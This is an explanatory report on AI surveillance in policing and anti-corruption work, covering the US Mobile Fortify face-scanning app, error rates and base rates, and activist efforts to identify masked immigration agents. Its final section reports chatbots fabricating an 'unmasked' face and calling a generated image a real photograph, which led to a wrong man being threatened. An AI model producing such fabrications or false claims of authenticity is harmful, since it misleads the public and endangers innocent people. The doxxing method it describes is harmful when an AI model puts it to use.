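# AI That Watches Citizens and AI That Watches Officials: Policing, Anti-Corruption and the Risk of Misuse

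## Who watches, who is watched and who can punish

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify people, trace their movements and estimate who is likely to break a rule. Citizens, journalists and civic groups use similar methods to check what officials do and spend. An immigration agent in the United States can point a phone at a stranger, and software compares the face with stored photographs and returns the most likely matches. In Brazil, a program called Rosie checked politicians' expense claims and posted the suspicious ones on Twitter.

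Both programs pick a few records out of a great many, and both are sometimes wrong, but what happens next is very different. An agent who believes a wrong match can detain that person on the spot. The people who ran Rosie could publish a doubtful restaurant bill and hope somebody followed it up, but they had no power to fine or dismiss the politician who had claimed it. It therefore matters whether the watcher or somebody else can punish, as well as who watches and who is watched.

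### Four directions of watching

Much of the writing on this subject concerns corruption, which researchers commonly define as the abuse of entrusted power for private gain. The term covers both a head of state who embezzles public money and a traffic officer who asks a driver for a bribe. A tool against corruption or any other offence is top-down when a government runs it to examine citizens or its own officials, and bottom-up when citizens, journalists or civic groups run it to examine officials.

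"Top-down" therefore covers two situations that may have little in common beyond who owns the system. When police run a stranger's face through a database, the stranger usually doesn't know what the records contain. Staff scored by their own ministry took the job knowing that someone would check their conduct, and the senior ones may be able to get the tool switched off. Citizens can also use cameras and databases to watch each other, which neither label covers.

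| Who watches | Who is watched | Who can punish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Citizens | The same government, through its police, agencies and courts | An agent scans a stranger's face |
| Government | Its own officials | The officials' superiors, and the courts | Zero Trust, a Chinese system that looked for signs of corruption among officials |
| Citizens, journalists, civic groups | Officials | Voters, prosecutors and courts, if they take the matter up | Rosie |
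| Citizens | Other citizens | Employers, neighbours and online crowds; the state, if someone files a report | A user posts a stranger's name and address |

The line between top-down and bottom-up tools is not always clear. In *Who Acts, and Who Is Watched?*, Aizupiete and Jekabsone (2026) surveyed anti-corruption tools in the European Union and sorted each by who developed it, whom it monitors and who uses it from day to day. These criteria can conflict. Aizupiete and Jekabsone classed Digiwhist, a procurement-transparency project by a consortium of six universities, as top-down. Nearly all the other tools they found were also top-down. The only bottom-up one, a Hungarian site called The Red Flags that checked procurement documents and published the risky ones, has been inactive since 2023. They searched with Google and ChatGPT, so they may well have missed small civic projects.

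### Whether watching back helps

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction author, argued in *The Transparent Society* that citizens' best defence against surveillance is to watch those who watch them. In *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008) objected that this ignores differences in power. In his example of a police stop, an officer who sees a citizen's identity card can search databases, open a record under that name or add it to a watch list. A citizen who sees the officer's card gains nothing comparable. Schneier argues that the same new fact helps the stronger party far more. Forced openness in government therefore narrows the power gap between government and citizens, while forced openness among ordinary people widens it.

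Brin (2015), in *What elites DO to us is more important than what they know*, answered that citizens can see less than elites do and still deter officials from harming them, because their greater numbers make up for the difference.

Schneier's own evidence gives Brin some support. In 2005 New York police arrested a seventeen-year-old over a shooting that a security camera had captured. A detective denied under oath having questioned the suspect, who had secretly recorded the interrogation on an MP3 player. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered seven years instead of fifteen, and the detective was indicted for perjury. But the recording had this effect only because it reached people who could bring charges. Where police, prosecutors and courts protect one another, it might have changed nothing. Brin concedes something similar in a reply to a reader, writing that watching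 from below can work only in a society that is already largely free.

### The case for AI against corruption

*The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption* (Köbis, Starke and Rahwan, 2022) discusses AI anti-corruption tools in terms of power. It is an essay with no new data, but its division of these tools into top-down and bottom-up has become a common starting point for work on the subject.

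Köbis and colleagues begin with why AI appeals to people who fight corruption. Machine-learning systems find patterns in examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote down, and researchers have used them to predict embezzlement or bribery from news reports, police archives and financial data. AI can also search more material than people can, such as leaked files on the shell companies through which kleptocrats hide money. And an algorithm has no personal interests and doesn't tire. This apparent impartiality matters most in a "corruption trap", where the people whose job is to fight corruption take part in it. Police officers may drop an investigation for a bribe, for example, or prosecutors may choose their targets to suit a political agenda. Köbis and colleagues reason that with no human in the loop, nobody could tamper with the process.

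People still choose an AI system's training data, set the threshold for a flag and decide what to do with each flag. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, warned in a 2025 brief that no such technology will succeed when the people who deploy it also profit from corruption. *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption* (Resimić, 2025), a review for U4 and the campaign organisation Transparency International, reports broad agreement among scholars that AI should add to existing anti-corruption work and not replace it. Resimić sees immediate value in using AI for dull jobs such as turning PDF files into spreadsheets or pulling names and dates out of documents.

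Köbis and colleagues are themselves wary, first because of the data. Corrupt people hide what they do, so nobody has a reliable set of true cases from which a system could learn. A Brazilian project named MARA calculated corruption scores for individuals from past convictions, and if politics had shaped those convictions, the scores would reflect the same bias. News reports don't solve the problem, because the number of corruption stories depends partly on how free the press is. Resimić adds that a model trained on the cases auditors happened to catch gets good at finding similar cases, which entrenches the auditors' blind spots.

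A tool can flag an innocent person or lawful act (a false positive) or miss a real offence (a false negative). Setting a given tool to flag cases less readily usually means fewer false positives but more false negatives. The stigma of a corruption accusation may last even after the accusation is disproved, while missed cases cost public money and may lead people to suspect that someone in power has tampered with the system.

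It is hard to settle how much the system should decide on its own, because human control lets corrupt people influence decisions again, while full automation removes checks that might catch a false accusation. Staff who work with such a tool may follow it blindly, become worse at recognizing a bribe in an indirect remark, or feel that reporting corruption is no longer their job.

### Why direction might matter

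The article's best-known claim is that top-down tools tend to consolidate power while bottom-up tools can help to shift it. To catch corrupt officials by machine, a government needs bank records, property transfers and purchases in one place, along with software to combine them. It can then use the same data and software to look for critics as easily as for bribes. Where the rule of law is weak, incumbents already use anti-corruption campaigns against their opponents, and a better tool may just make those campaigns more efficient. Bottom-up tools offer some of the same analytical help to people who don't control a police force.

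In an earlier version, *Artificial Intelligence as an Anti-Corruption Tool (AI-ACT)*, Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2021) wrote that anti-corruption AI, unlike other crime-fighting AI, was not a tool for governments to scrutinise citizens. The article published in 2022 dropped that claim and describes top-down tools as examining both public servants and citizens. The change seems right, because an official's bank statement also shows whom the official pays. For the consolidation claim, though, the article relies mostly on general research showing that concentrated power leads to abuse, plus a few early cases. A proper test has to compare how people have misused each kind of tool.

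Bottom-up tools may be unsafe or ineffective. A program for reporting corruption could turn into a denunciation campaign, in which people use accusations to settle scores. I Paid a Bribe, an Indian website that had collected more than 197,000 reports, guarded against this by preventing users from naming individual officials. Access is also unequal, because governments and companies keep most of the useful data, and taking part usually requires a smartphone, an internet connection and some technical skill. Such projects also work better where the press is free, and many of the places that need them most lack a free press.

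Volunteers' enthusiasm also fades. Nigerian truckers and traders once used a system called TRIMS to report where officials at checkpoints had extorted bribes from them, but its website has since disappeared. Köbis and colleagues suggest that AI could keep volunteers going by sending them personal messages. In one experiment, a Twitter bot called Botivist contacted people who had complained about corruption and got a 45% response rate. A reply doesn't mean that an official will be convicted, and Köbis and colleagues accept that publishing information achieves little unless somebody acts on it.

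*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) addresses another obstacle, the difficulty of understanding what a modern agency does. It argues that AI can make this easier for legislators and members of the public, but lists manipulation, astroturfing (campaigns that pose as spontaneous public opinion) and unequal use of the technology among the risks.

### Corrupt AI and honest error

An AI tool can do harm because somebody abuses it or because it makes mistakes, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. Köbis, Starke and Edward-Gill (2022), in a working paper for Transparency International, introduced the term "corrupt AI" for the abuse of AI systems by public power holders for private gain. An official can do this by designing a system for a corrupt purpose, manipulating one built in good faith, or using a sound one for a corrupt end. Transparency International's *Addressing Corrupt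 Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes intention part of the definition and excludes unintended consequences. Its examples include procurement software programmed to favour certain vendors, and surveillance that weakens civil rights.

It is an error when software confuses two similar faces and police detain the wrong person, but it is corrupt AI when an official adds a rival's face to a watch list to stay in office. Private gain is meant broadly here, and Transparency International's *Bribes for bias* counts a politician who commissions a deepfake, a realistic fabricated video, to discredit an opponent and keep power. Many uses fall into neither category. For example, a government may legally use an accurate tool for a purpose that many of its citizens think wrong, without anyone making a private gain.

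*Bribes for bias* also gives reasons why AI might make deliberate abuse easier. An official can hide behind the system's complexity and never meets the victims. Changing an algorithm can affect millions of people, while bribing one person might affect a hundred others. Automation leaves fewer employees who could notice and report the abuse. Where code and training data are secret, an outsider who finds a skewed result will struggle to show that it was intentional.

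### What a flag is worth

Even an accurate tool, used honestly, can produce mostly wrong flags when the offence is rare. Suppose politicians file 100,000 expense claims, of which 1,000 (1%) are improper. A tool that catches 80% of the improper claims and wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 proper ones would raise 800 correct flags and 4,950 false ones. About 14% of its 5,750 flags would be correct.

People often expect a much higher figure, because a tool that errs on only 5% of proper claims sounds 95% reliable. What they leave out is the base rate, the share of all cases examined that are in fact offences. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the share of offences that the tool catches and *f* the share of lawful cases that it wrongly flags, then

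share of flags that are right = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

With the numbers above, this is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0495), or 0.14. The same tool would be right in 64% of its flags if one claim in ten were improper, and in fewer than 2% if one in a thousand were.

Whether 14% is good depends on what happens after a flag. Suppose a flag only prompts a clerk to open the claim, look at the receipt and perhaps write to the politician. At ten minutes a claim, checking the flagged claims takes about 960 hours, against nearly 17,000 hours for every claim, and gives the office a chance to find 800 of the 1,000 improper ones. Most auditors would readily accept the 4,950 needless checks, many of which end without the politician hearing of them.

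If a flag led straight to an arrest, and each claim belonged to a different person, police would arrest about six innocent people for every guilty one. A stricter setting that wrongly flagged only 0.5% of proper claims, but as a result caught only half of the improper ones, would raise 500 true flags and 495 false ones, so nearly half of the arrests would still be mistakes. An arrest therefore needs further evidence that doesn't come from the tool.

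In real cases, nobody knows the base rate of a hidden offence. The 80% is also uncertain, because testers can only measure it against offences that somebody has already found.

Publishing a suspicion is more serious than questioning someone in private, but less serious than an arrest. In the 2021 paper, Köbis and colleagues argued that top-down tools can tolerate more false positives because a compliance officer checks each flag in private, while bottom-up tools should be more lenient because they often publish suspicions directly. This advice is sound for expense claims, but it fails when a government acts on a flag before anyone has checked it. The wrongful accusation they cite to support caution about bottom-up tools came from face recognition and led to an arrest.

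## Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app of US immigration agents

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that US immigration agents use to try to identify strangers by their faces. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which polices the country's borders, built it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, also uses it. Both agencies belong to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Agents began using the app in May 2025, but DHS didn't confirm that it existed until January 2026. Agents can arrest someone based on a wrong name from the app before anyone has checked it.

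### What happens during a scan

Much of what outsiders know about the app comes from a Privacy Threshold Analysis, a form DHS staff fill in to decide whether a new system needs a full privacy review. The news site 404 Media obtained it through a public-records request. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises the procedure in *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

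The agent photographs the person's face, and the app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which normally checks travellers entering or leaving the country. Software there compares the picture with stored photographs. If it finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingertips with the same phone, and another system compares the prints with the largest biometric database in the US government. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, the app can also read the text on identity documents. ICE does not own the matching software and did not test it, and its agents see the results that CBP's systems send back.

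After a match, the screen can show a name, date of birth, nationality and "alien number" (the file number DHS gives to noncitizens), and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* took this list from the user manuals. Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* adds possible visa overstays, possible citizenship and family relationships. Without a match, the agent learns nothing more about the person, according to *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide by Just Futures Law for immigrants and their supporters. CBP keeps the picture and its location for fifteen years, whether or not there is a match. People cannot refuse the scan, and agents don't have to tell them about it.

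DHS has not released a policy on what agents should do with a result, but a video from Chicago gives some idea of the practice. In the video, described in 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street*, a Border Patrol agent stops two boys on bikes. One says he was born in the United States but has no identity card with him. The agent asks a colleague, "can you do facial?" The colleague turns the boy to face the sun, holds a phone in front of him for a couple of seconds, looks at the screen and asks him to confirm his name.

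### Scores, thresholds and look-alikes

The colleague had good reason to turn the boy towards the sun, because face recognition depends heavily on picture quality. CBP uses software from the Japanese company NEC that converts each face into a template, according to Biometric Update's article *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. A template is in effect a long list of numbers. The software scores how similar two templates are.

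Two pictures of the same person never produce exactly the same template, because the light, the angle and the person's age vary, and pictures of different people can produce similar ones. Whoever runs the system therefore has to choose a threshold, the similarity score above which it reports a match. A higher threshold means fewer wrong names but more missed matches.

Checking a traveller against her own passport photograph takes one comparison, but searching for an unknown person takes one for every stored image, and each comparison is another chance of a mistake. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers only once in a million comparisons. A search of 200 million images, the number in the manuals, would then turn up about 200 strangers. To return a wrong name in only one search in a hundred, the software could make at most about one such mistake in 20 billion comparisons. The pool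 may be larger. Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) put the number of face images in the underlying databases at more than 1.2 billion.

Someone who crossed the border unseen and never applied for a visa may have no photograph in any of these databases. If so, any name the software returns for that person is wrong, however high the score. For all these reasons, a match is only a lead, and the agent still needs evidence that doesn't depend on the face.

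Fingerprints could supply that evidence, but the procedure calls for them only after the face search has failed. A person who is wrongly matched needs the second check most but doesn't automatically get it. This is a strong reason to set a high threshold for a match, because people whom the face search misses can still give their fingerprints.

Nobody outside the government can tell whether CBP has set it that way. DHS has not disclosed the app's error rate, the magazine Mother Jones (2026) noted, and its inventory entry gives no threshold. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, worried that ICE might even want a system that produces as many matches as possible, because a match gives agents a formal reason to detain somebody. Straight Arrow News repeated his remark in *Facial recognition app gives ICE access to 200 million images*. Laperruque was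 guessing, but DHS could address much of this concern by publishing the threshold and its test results.

### Scale, and a version for local police

By January 2026 agents had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to court filings cited by Mother Jones. That is an average of over 400 scans a day. The total is the number of uses, not people, and agents have scanned at least some people twice.

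DHS runs many other AI systems. *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (FedScoop, 2026) counted more than 200 active uses in the January 2026 inventory, nearly 37% more than in July 2025. Other sources give a total of 238, which probably includes uses that DHS had already retired. CBP and ICE account for more than half of the uses, and *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (Nextgov, 2026) found that ICE's total had nearly doubled in a year. According to *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* (Biometric Update), three advocacy groups wrote in June 2026 that DHS keeps more than 60 further uses on an internal list.

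Local police have had similar apps. ICE can authorize them to enforce immigration law under 287(g) agreements, named after a section of that law. In November 2025 CBP released an app for these officers called Mobile Identify, but withdrew it by the end of the year. In June 2026 *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) revealed a DHS document about another app, the ICE Task Force Module, which might go to more than a thousand agencies. The document gives its launch date as September 2025, so some officers may have been using it before the public heard of it.

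According to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, the app compares a face with more than 250 million government records. It then tells the officer either to "not detain or arrest" the person or to get more information from ICE using a reference code. This protects privacy by keeping personal details from thousands of local officers, but until ICE replies, the officer has no name to check against the person's driving licence. Clare Garvie of New York University's Policing Project told NPR that she couldn't tell whether officers need suspicion before they scan somebody or may photograph anyone they like.

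### Wrong names, and scans of citizens and protesters

The best-documented error happened in Oregon in 2025. During an immigration raid, agents scanned a woman they had detained, and the app returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media reported this in *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, based on a CBP official's testimony, so it is hard to dismiss as a detainee's complaint. Two names for one face reveal an error, but a single wrong name would have given no warning, and a second scan could easily have repeated it.

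ICE had told members of Congress that the app's result is a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status, and that agents should trust it over a birth certificate. The department's inventory entry lists only "possible matches", which contradicts ICE's claim and is much closer to how the technology works.

In January 2026 about a dozen agents surrounded the car of a Somali American Uber driver at Minneapolis airport. He had been a US citizen for almost ten years, and one agent remarked that his accent differed from the agent's own. By the driver's account, the app identified him as somebody called "Ali". The agents scanned him again, failed to identify him and left. He and a small crowd were filming, so the stop might have ended differently in private. DHS declined to answer Mother Jones's questions about the stop.

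These cases show that the app makes mistakes, but not how often. If one scan in a thousand gave a wrong name, 100,000 scans would have produced a hundred wrong names, and the people affected may never have learned why agents singled them out. Gibbons-Shapiro (2026) writes in *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* that the software is less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers have found such gaps in other face-recognition systems, but there are no published tests to show how large the gap is in this one.

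A correct match can also be a problem. In Chicago, agents got out of an SUV without number plates and questioned a 23-year-old who was walking home from the gym. He told them he was a citizen, but they let him go only after scanning his face, as 404 Media reported in *How a US Citizen Was Scanned With ICE's Facial Recognition Tech*. The scan may well have shortened the stop, but he had done nothing to justify one, and under the app's rules the government can keep his photograph for fifteen years.

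Agents also photograph people who protest against them or film them. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin acknowledged at a congressional hearing in June 2026 that DHS had used face recognition on protesters. He said the department had found that some people at a protest in Newark had also been at protests in Oregon. In Maine, an agent told a woman who was observing ICE that the department had "a nice little database" and now considered her a domestic terrorist. The administration denies having a database of protesters. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, suspects that the dispute is over what to call it, since the app needs stored pictures to work.

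The effects can extend to air travel. Just Futures Law mentions reports of people who lost their fast-track security privileges soon after agents scanned them. Kimery (2026), in *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics*, used court records from Maine to show how ICE's data on a person can reach CBP's border screening. Activists have used face recognition on masked agents in return, but they can't put an agent on a government screening list.

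### How the app got approval

ICE and CBP completed the privacy form in February 2025, about three months before agents started using the app. The privacy officers of both agencies concluded in the form that Mobile Fortify required a full Privacy Impact Assessment and a public notice describing the records it would create. ICE published neither and relied instead on a 2019 assessment of one of its existing databases. Biometric Update objects that the older document covers the biometrics of people ICE already knows, while Mobile Fortify exists to collect the faces of people ICE doesn't know. This objection is convincing, and the agencies' own privacy officers had evidently seen that the app needed new privacy documents.

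DHS had also dropped some of its own rules. In 2023 it issued Directive 026-11, which set department-wide requirements for face recognition, including tests for bias, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. Records reviewed by WIRED show that DHS approved the app after removing department-wide limits on the technology and dismantling its centralised privacy reviews. Mother Jones reports that DHS removed a policy of this kind from its website in October 2025, months after the app launched. Both accounts would be right if DHS had stopped applying the rules well before it took down the page. DHS has not published a replacement.

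DHS classes Mobile Fortify as "high-impact", a category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Such systems need testing before they go into use, an impact assessment, trained operators, a fail-safe and a way to appeal. In January 2026, eight months after the launch, the inventory listed all of these as "in-progress" for ICE's use of the app.

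The White House budget office had told agencies to finish this work by 3 April 2026 or to "safely discontinue" the system. DHS updated its inventory in July, months late, and had by then generally filled in the sections on risk, FedScoop reported in *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Safeguards added after more than 100,000 scans came too late to protect the people already scanned. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body that might have looked into the app, had lost much of its membership and could do little.

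### The department's defence

DHS argues that agents in the field often have to identify people from very little information by searching several unconnected systems, and that one app that searches them all saves time. The department says the app is for immigration enforcement, authorised investigations and the protection of victims. It told Mother Jones that Mobile Fortify is a lawful tool that supports "accurate identity and immigration-status verification". According to Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*, the department told The Washington Post that the app operates under "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on access to the data, its use and how long the government keeps it. It told NPR that its methods are constitutional and respect privacy and civil liberties. As legal authority, DHS cites immigration statutes that allow agents to verify people's identity. It sees the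 app for local police as a way to equip the officers who help with deportations.

This is partly persuasive. Before the app existed, immigration agents had to judge the people they stopped by their papers, their answers and sometimes, as in Minneapolis, their accents. A good face match is better evidence than an accent, and it can clear a citizen who has left his wallet at home. To show that the app helps overall, DHS would have to compare how often agents detain the wrong person with and without it, but it has published no such comparison. The app might even cause more mistaken stops in total, since agents who can check a stranger in seconds have less reason to hesitate before stopping one.

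The claims about privacy are weaker. Keeping a citizen's picture for fifteen years, even when it matched nothing, seems inconsistent with the strict storage limit DHS claims. In 2023, CBP's director of field operations in New York told a Mother Jones reporter that the agency didn't store citizens' data from airports for more than twelve hours. DHS has a formal privacy process, but ICE did not follow through on that process's conclusion. The claim of accuracy can't be checked while the test results stay secret.

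### What other databases add to a scan

A match is useful to an agent only because of the records linked to it. In April 2025 ICE gave the data-analysis company Palantir 30 million dollars to build ImmigrationOS, a surveillance platform. Palantir also supplies a tool called ELITE, which uses generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants and criminal histories. According to Gibbons-Shapiro, ELITE estimates where a person lives and attaches a "confidence score" based on the age and probable accuracy of the records. Palantir has also built individual profiles for DHS from sources such as the tax authority and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

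ICE can use software like ELITE to decide which places to visit, and Mobile Fortify to decide whom to arrest there. DHS rates the two tools separately. It does not consider ELITE high-impact, on the grounds that the tool only produces addresses and no decision about a person rests mainly on them. But this rating does not account for the people living or working near those addresses whom agents scan when they arrive, including some who were never on any list.

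Linking records also makes a false match worse. An agent who sees only a wrong name may soon notice that it doesn't fit. If the name comes with a deportation order, an address and a family, the agent seems to have several reasons to believe it, although all these details belong to someone else and depend on the same bad match. DHS wants to go further and build a single search engine for faces, fingerprints and iris scans from all its agencies. WIRED pointed out that the department would first have to make old records in different formats compatible. The Traveler Verification Service began as a check on people entering and leaving the country, so its use on city streets is a clear case of function creep, the use of a tool for purposes beyond its original one.

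### What a wrongly matched person can do

During the stop, a wrongly matched person can do very little. They can show papers, but ICE has said that an agent may disregard even a birth certificate, and some agents have reportedly done so. In January 2026 the app had no working appeal process, and people who don't know they were scanned have no reason to look for one. Most people would have to go to court afterwards.

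The most useful ruling so far concerns local police and a different face-recognition search. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested a man for check fraud after a face match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead, ID Tech reported in *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. The man still has to prove his case. CBS News counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States (*Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*).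 One woman from Tennessee spent six months in detention over thefts in North Dakota and is suing for ten million dollars, ABC News reported in *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

It is much harder to sue an immigration agent than a local police officer. The civil-rights law that people usually use to sue local police doesn't cover federal officers, and in Egbert v. Boule (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let a man claim damages from a Border Patrol agent directly under the Constitution. He could still have brought some claims against the government itself, and a victim of false arrest can do the same. Local officers who scan faces for ICE may get the same protection as federal agents, because the law behind the 287(g) agreements treats them as federal officers in lawsuits over that work.

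Other lawsuits challenge the policy rather than individual agents. Illinois and Chicago sued DHS over Mobile Fortify in January 2026, and the American Civil Liberties Union has brought a class action over stops and face scans that it says depend on perceived race. Lawrence (2026) reported in *JUST IN* that in September a judge in Alabama let a citizen whom immigration officers had detained three times continue his case against DHS and demand its internal records. His case isn't about a face match, but it could show how the department tells officers to treat proof of citizenship. By early December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether Mobile Fortify is lawful.

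The European Union restricts police face recognition by law, but Congress has passed no comparable law. One House bill would limit the app to ports of entry and stop DHS from sharing it with local police, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Mobile Fortify Fact Sheet*. As of June 2026, the bill had not advanced past introduction.

Winning in court helps only if ICE obeys the order. In early 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that, by his count, the agency had violated in 74 cases, as Tech Policy Press reported in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026).

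## Activists and internet users who put names to masked officers

People who want to complain about an immigration agent often can't identify the agent, because many wear masks and no name tag. Some activists have responded by building tools that identify officers. *Face Recognition Face-Off*, a newsletter article from 2020, described early examples in Hong Kong, Belarus and Portland, Oregon. The self-taught programmer in Portland said his system could recognise about 20% of the city's police, but he didn't release it. Five years later an artist in Los Angeles put a similar tool online for anyone to use.

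### Los Angeles: matching against police portraits

Kyle McDonald launched FuckLAPD.com in June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles. Users upload a photograph of a Los Angeles police officer, and the software compares it with more than 9,000 official portraits and returns a name and badge number. 404 Media's *‘FuckLAPD.com’ Lets Anyone Use Facial Recognition to Instantly Identify Cops* reported that McDonald was angry about police violence at the protests and about officers who covered their badges. The comparison runs on the user's own device, and according to the site, the picture is not kept or transmitted.

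The city had released the portraits in response to a journalist's public-records request (a legal demand for government documents), then sued the journalist to get them back. Another 321 officers, who said they worked undercover, announced that they would seek damages for the release, according to The Intercept's *Los Angeles Tries to Claw Back Public Records*. The city failed to get the portraits back and had to pay $300,000 towards its opponents' legal fees, according to TRT World's *Face to badge* (2025). By the time McDonald built his site, a local campaign group had already published the portraits in an online directory, along with salaries, assignments and some misconduct records.

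Matching is much safer against a small set of known faces. The software in the Mobile Fortify example returned about 200 strangers per search, but against 9,000 portraits it would return a stranger in fewer than one search in a hundred.

That calculation assumes a clear photograph, and the site warns that blurry pictures won't match. The calculation also doesn't account for whether the officer is in the set. Sheriff's deputies and federal agents may police the same protest, and since their portraits are missing, the software will either find no match or give a wrong name.

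McDonald's older project, ICESpy, has this problem. It compares faces with photographs of people who said on LinkedIn, around 2018, that they worked for ICE. WIRED (2026) found just over 700 people in a version of the list, only 39 of whom had "deportation officer" in their job title. ICE has since grown from 10,000 to 22,000 agents and officers. In one week in the summer of 2026, visitors tried two face searches, and McDonald said neither result could have been right.

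### ICE List: searching with a generated face

Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, founded the website ICE List in June 2025 to publish the names of immigration agents and their colleagues. He claimed that his experts could use AI to reveal a face if at least 35% of it was visible, and that his group had named at least 20 agents filmed in masks. Ng described the method in the Politico article *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* Skinner's team takes a screenshot from a video of a raid, and an AI model generates a guess at the whole face. Volunteers then upload the guess to PimEyes, a commercial face search engine, which looks for similar faces online and often turns up social-media profiles.

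Skinner estimated that about 60% of the results were wrong. If the 20 published names were all of the correct results, the method would also have produced about 30 wrong ones. The accuracy of the published names therefore depends almost entirely on the volunteers who check results before the site publishes them. Skinner said only that they use "another process", so outsiders can't judge how good it is.

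Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Ng that face recognition becomes rather unreliable when people search with an artificial image instead of the real face. In 2019 researchers at Georgetown University found that some police departments had made the same mistake, running face searches on altered photographs of suspects or on artists' sketches.

AI seems to have contributed much less to ICE List than the early publicity suggested. Skinner told WIRED in 2026 that the success of face recognition had been "overblown" and that the site relied mostly on manual research. WIRED found in January that most of the site's data came from what ICE employees had posted about themselves on LinkedIn. *Reverse Palantir* (Manríquez, 2026) describes hotel staff who sent in guest lists and baristas who photographed the names on agents' coffee cups. After an agent killed a man in Maine,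 the site asked local people for information, and Skinner says two people close to the agent came forward.

Leaks have produced far more names than any of this. In January 2026, according to Skinner, a DHS employee gave him the details of about 4,500 immigration staff. In October, hackers' files on more than 41,000 DHS employees and contractors appeared online. Manríquez (2026) reported in *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online* that ICE List promised to add enforcement staff from those files only after confirming them.

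Even when the names are accurate, it can still be unclear who belongs on such a list. The Associated Press (2026) found an entry for a man with no listed link to any agency. The site described his role as "Propagandist; Agitator". Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began blocking links to ICE List in January 2026 under its rules on personal information, according to TheWrap's *Meta Blocks Instagram and Facebook Users From Posting ‘ICE List’*.

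### Minneapolis: a false face and a false name

On 7 January 2026 an ICE agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old US citizen, in her car. Bystanders had filmed the agent, but a mask covered the lower half of his face, and DHS refused to name him. Within hours, users of the social network X uploaded screenshots and asked its chatbot, Grok, to remove the mask.

Grok produced pictures of a bare-faced man in the same uniform on the same street. One user wrote that Grok had made the image, as Duke (2026) showed in *Fact Check*, but others shared such images as real. A Facebook post asked readers to help identify the man and call the police. According to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026), one post with such an image drew more than a million views. When Gizmodo asked about a picture, Google's chatbot Gemini answered that it was probably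 a real photograph.

By the next morning a name was circulating with the face. Nobody has established where the name came from. Hillis (2026), of the fact-checking site Misbar, reported that Renée DiResta, an expert on disinformation, thought users had probably put the invented face through a reverse image search, which returned the wrong man. Her explanation fits the finding in Tuquero (2026), *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, that a gun-shop owner of that name in Springfield, Missouri, resembled the man in the pictures.

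The gun-shop owner had never been to Minnesota. He woke to find his Facebook pages full of accusations, and he and his family received threats. Meta then removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal. *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (Brumfiel, 2026) repeats his comment to a local newspaper that he had 20 inches of hair.

The publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, the state's largest newspaper, happened to have the same name. Thousands of hostile posts followed, including one that proposed finding "his address and whole history". Some people accused the newspaper of covering up the truth, and others called for a boycott.

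Crowds can make this kind of mistake without AI. *FACT FOCUS* (Goldin, 2026) described how people also accused a man with a Nazi tattoo who had been filmed outside a Minneapolis restaurant two days before the shooting. The video was real, but the accusers linked it to the wrong event. The Grok pictures were harder to dismiss because they seemed to show the suspect at the scene.

### Why software can't recover a covered face

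McDonald's Los Angeles site compares real photographs, which contain all the information it needs. A chatbot asked to remove a mask has no information about the nose, mouth and jaw underneath. It has learned from many pictures which lower faces tend to go with which eyes, hair and skin, and it draws a plausible one. Many different people could have the same upper face, so the result is a guess, and a second request will usually produce a different face.

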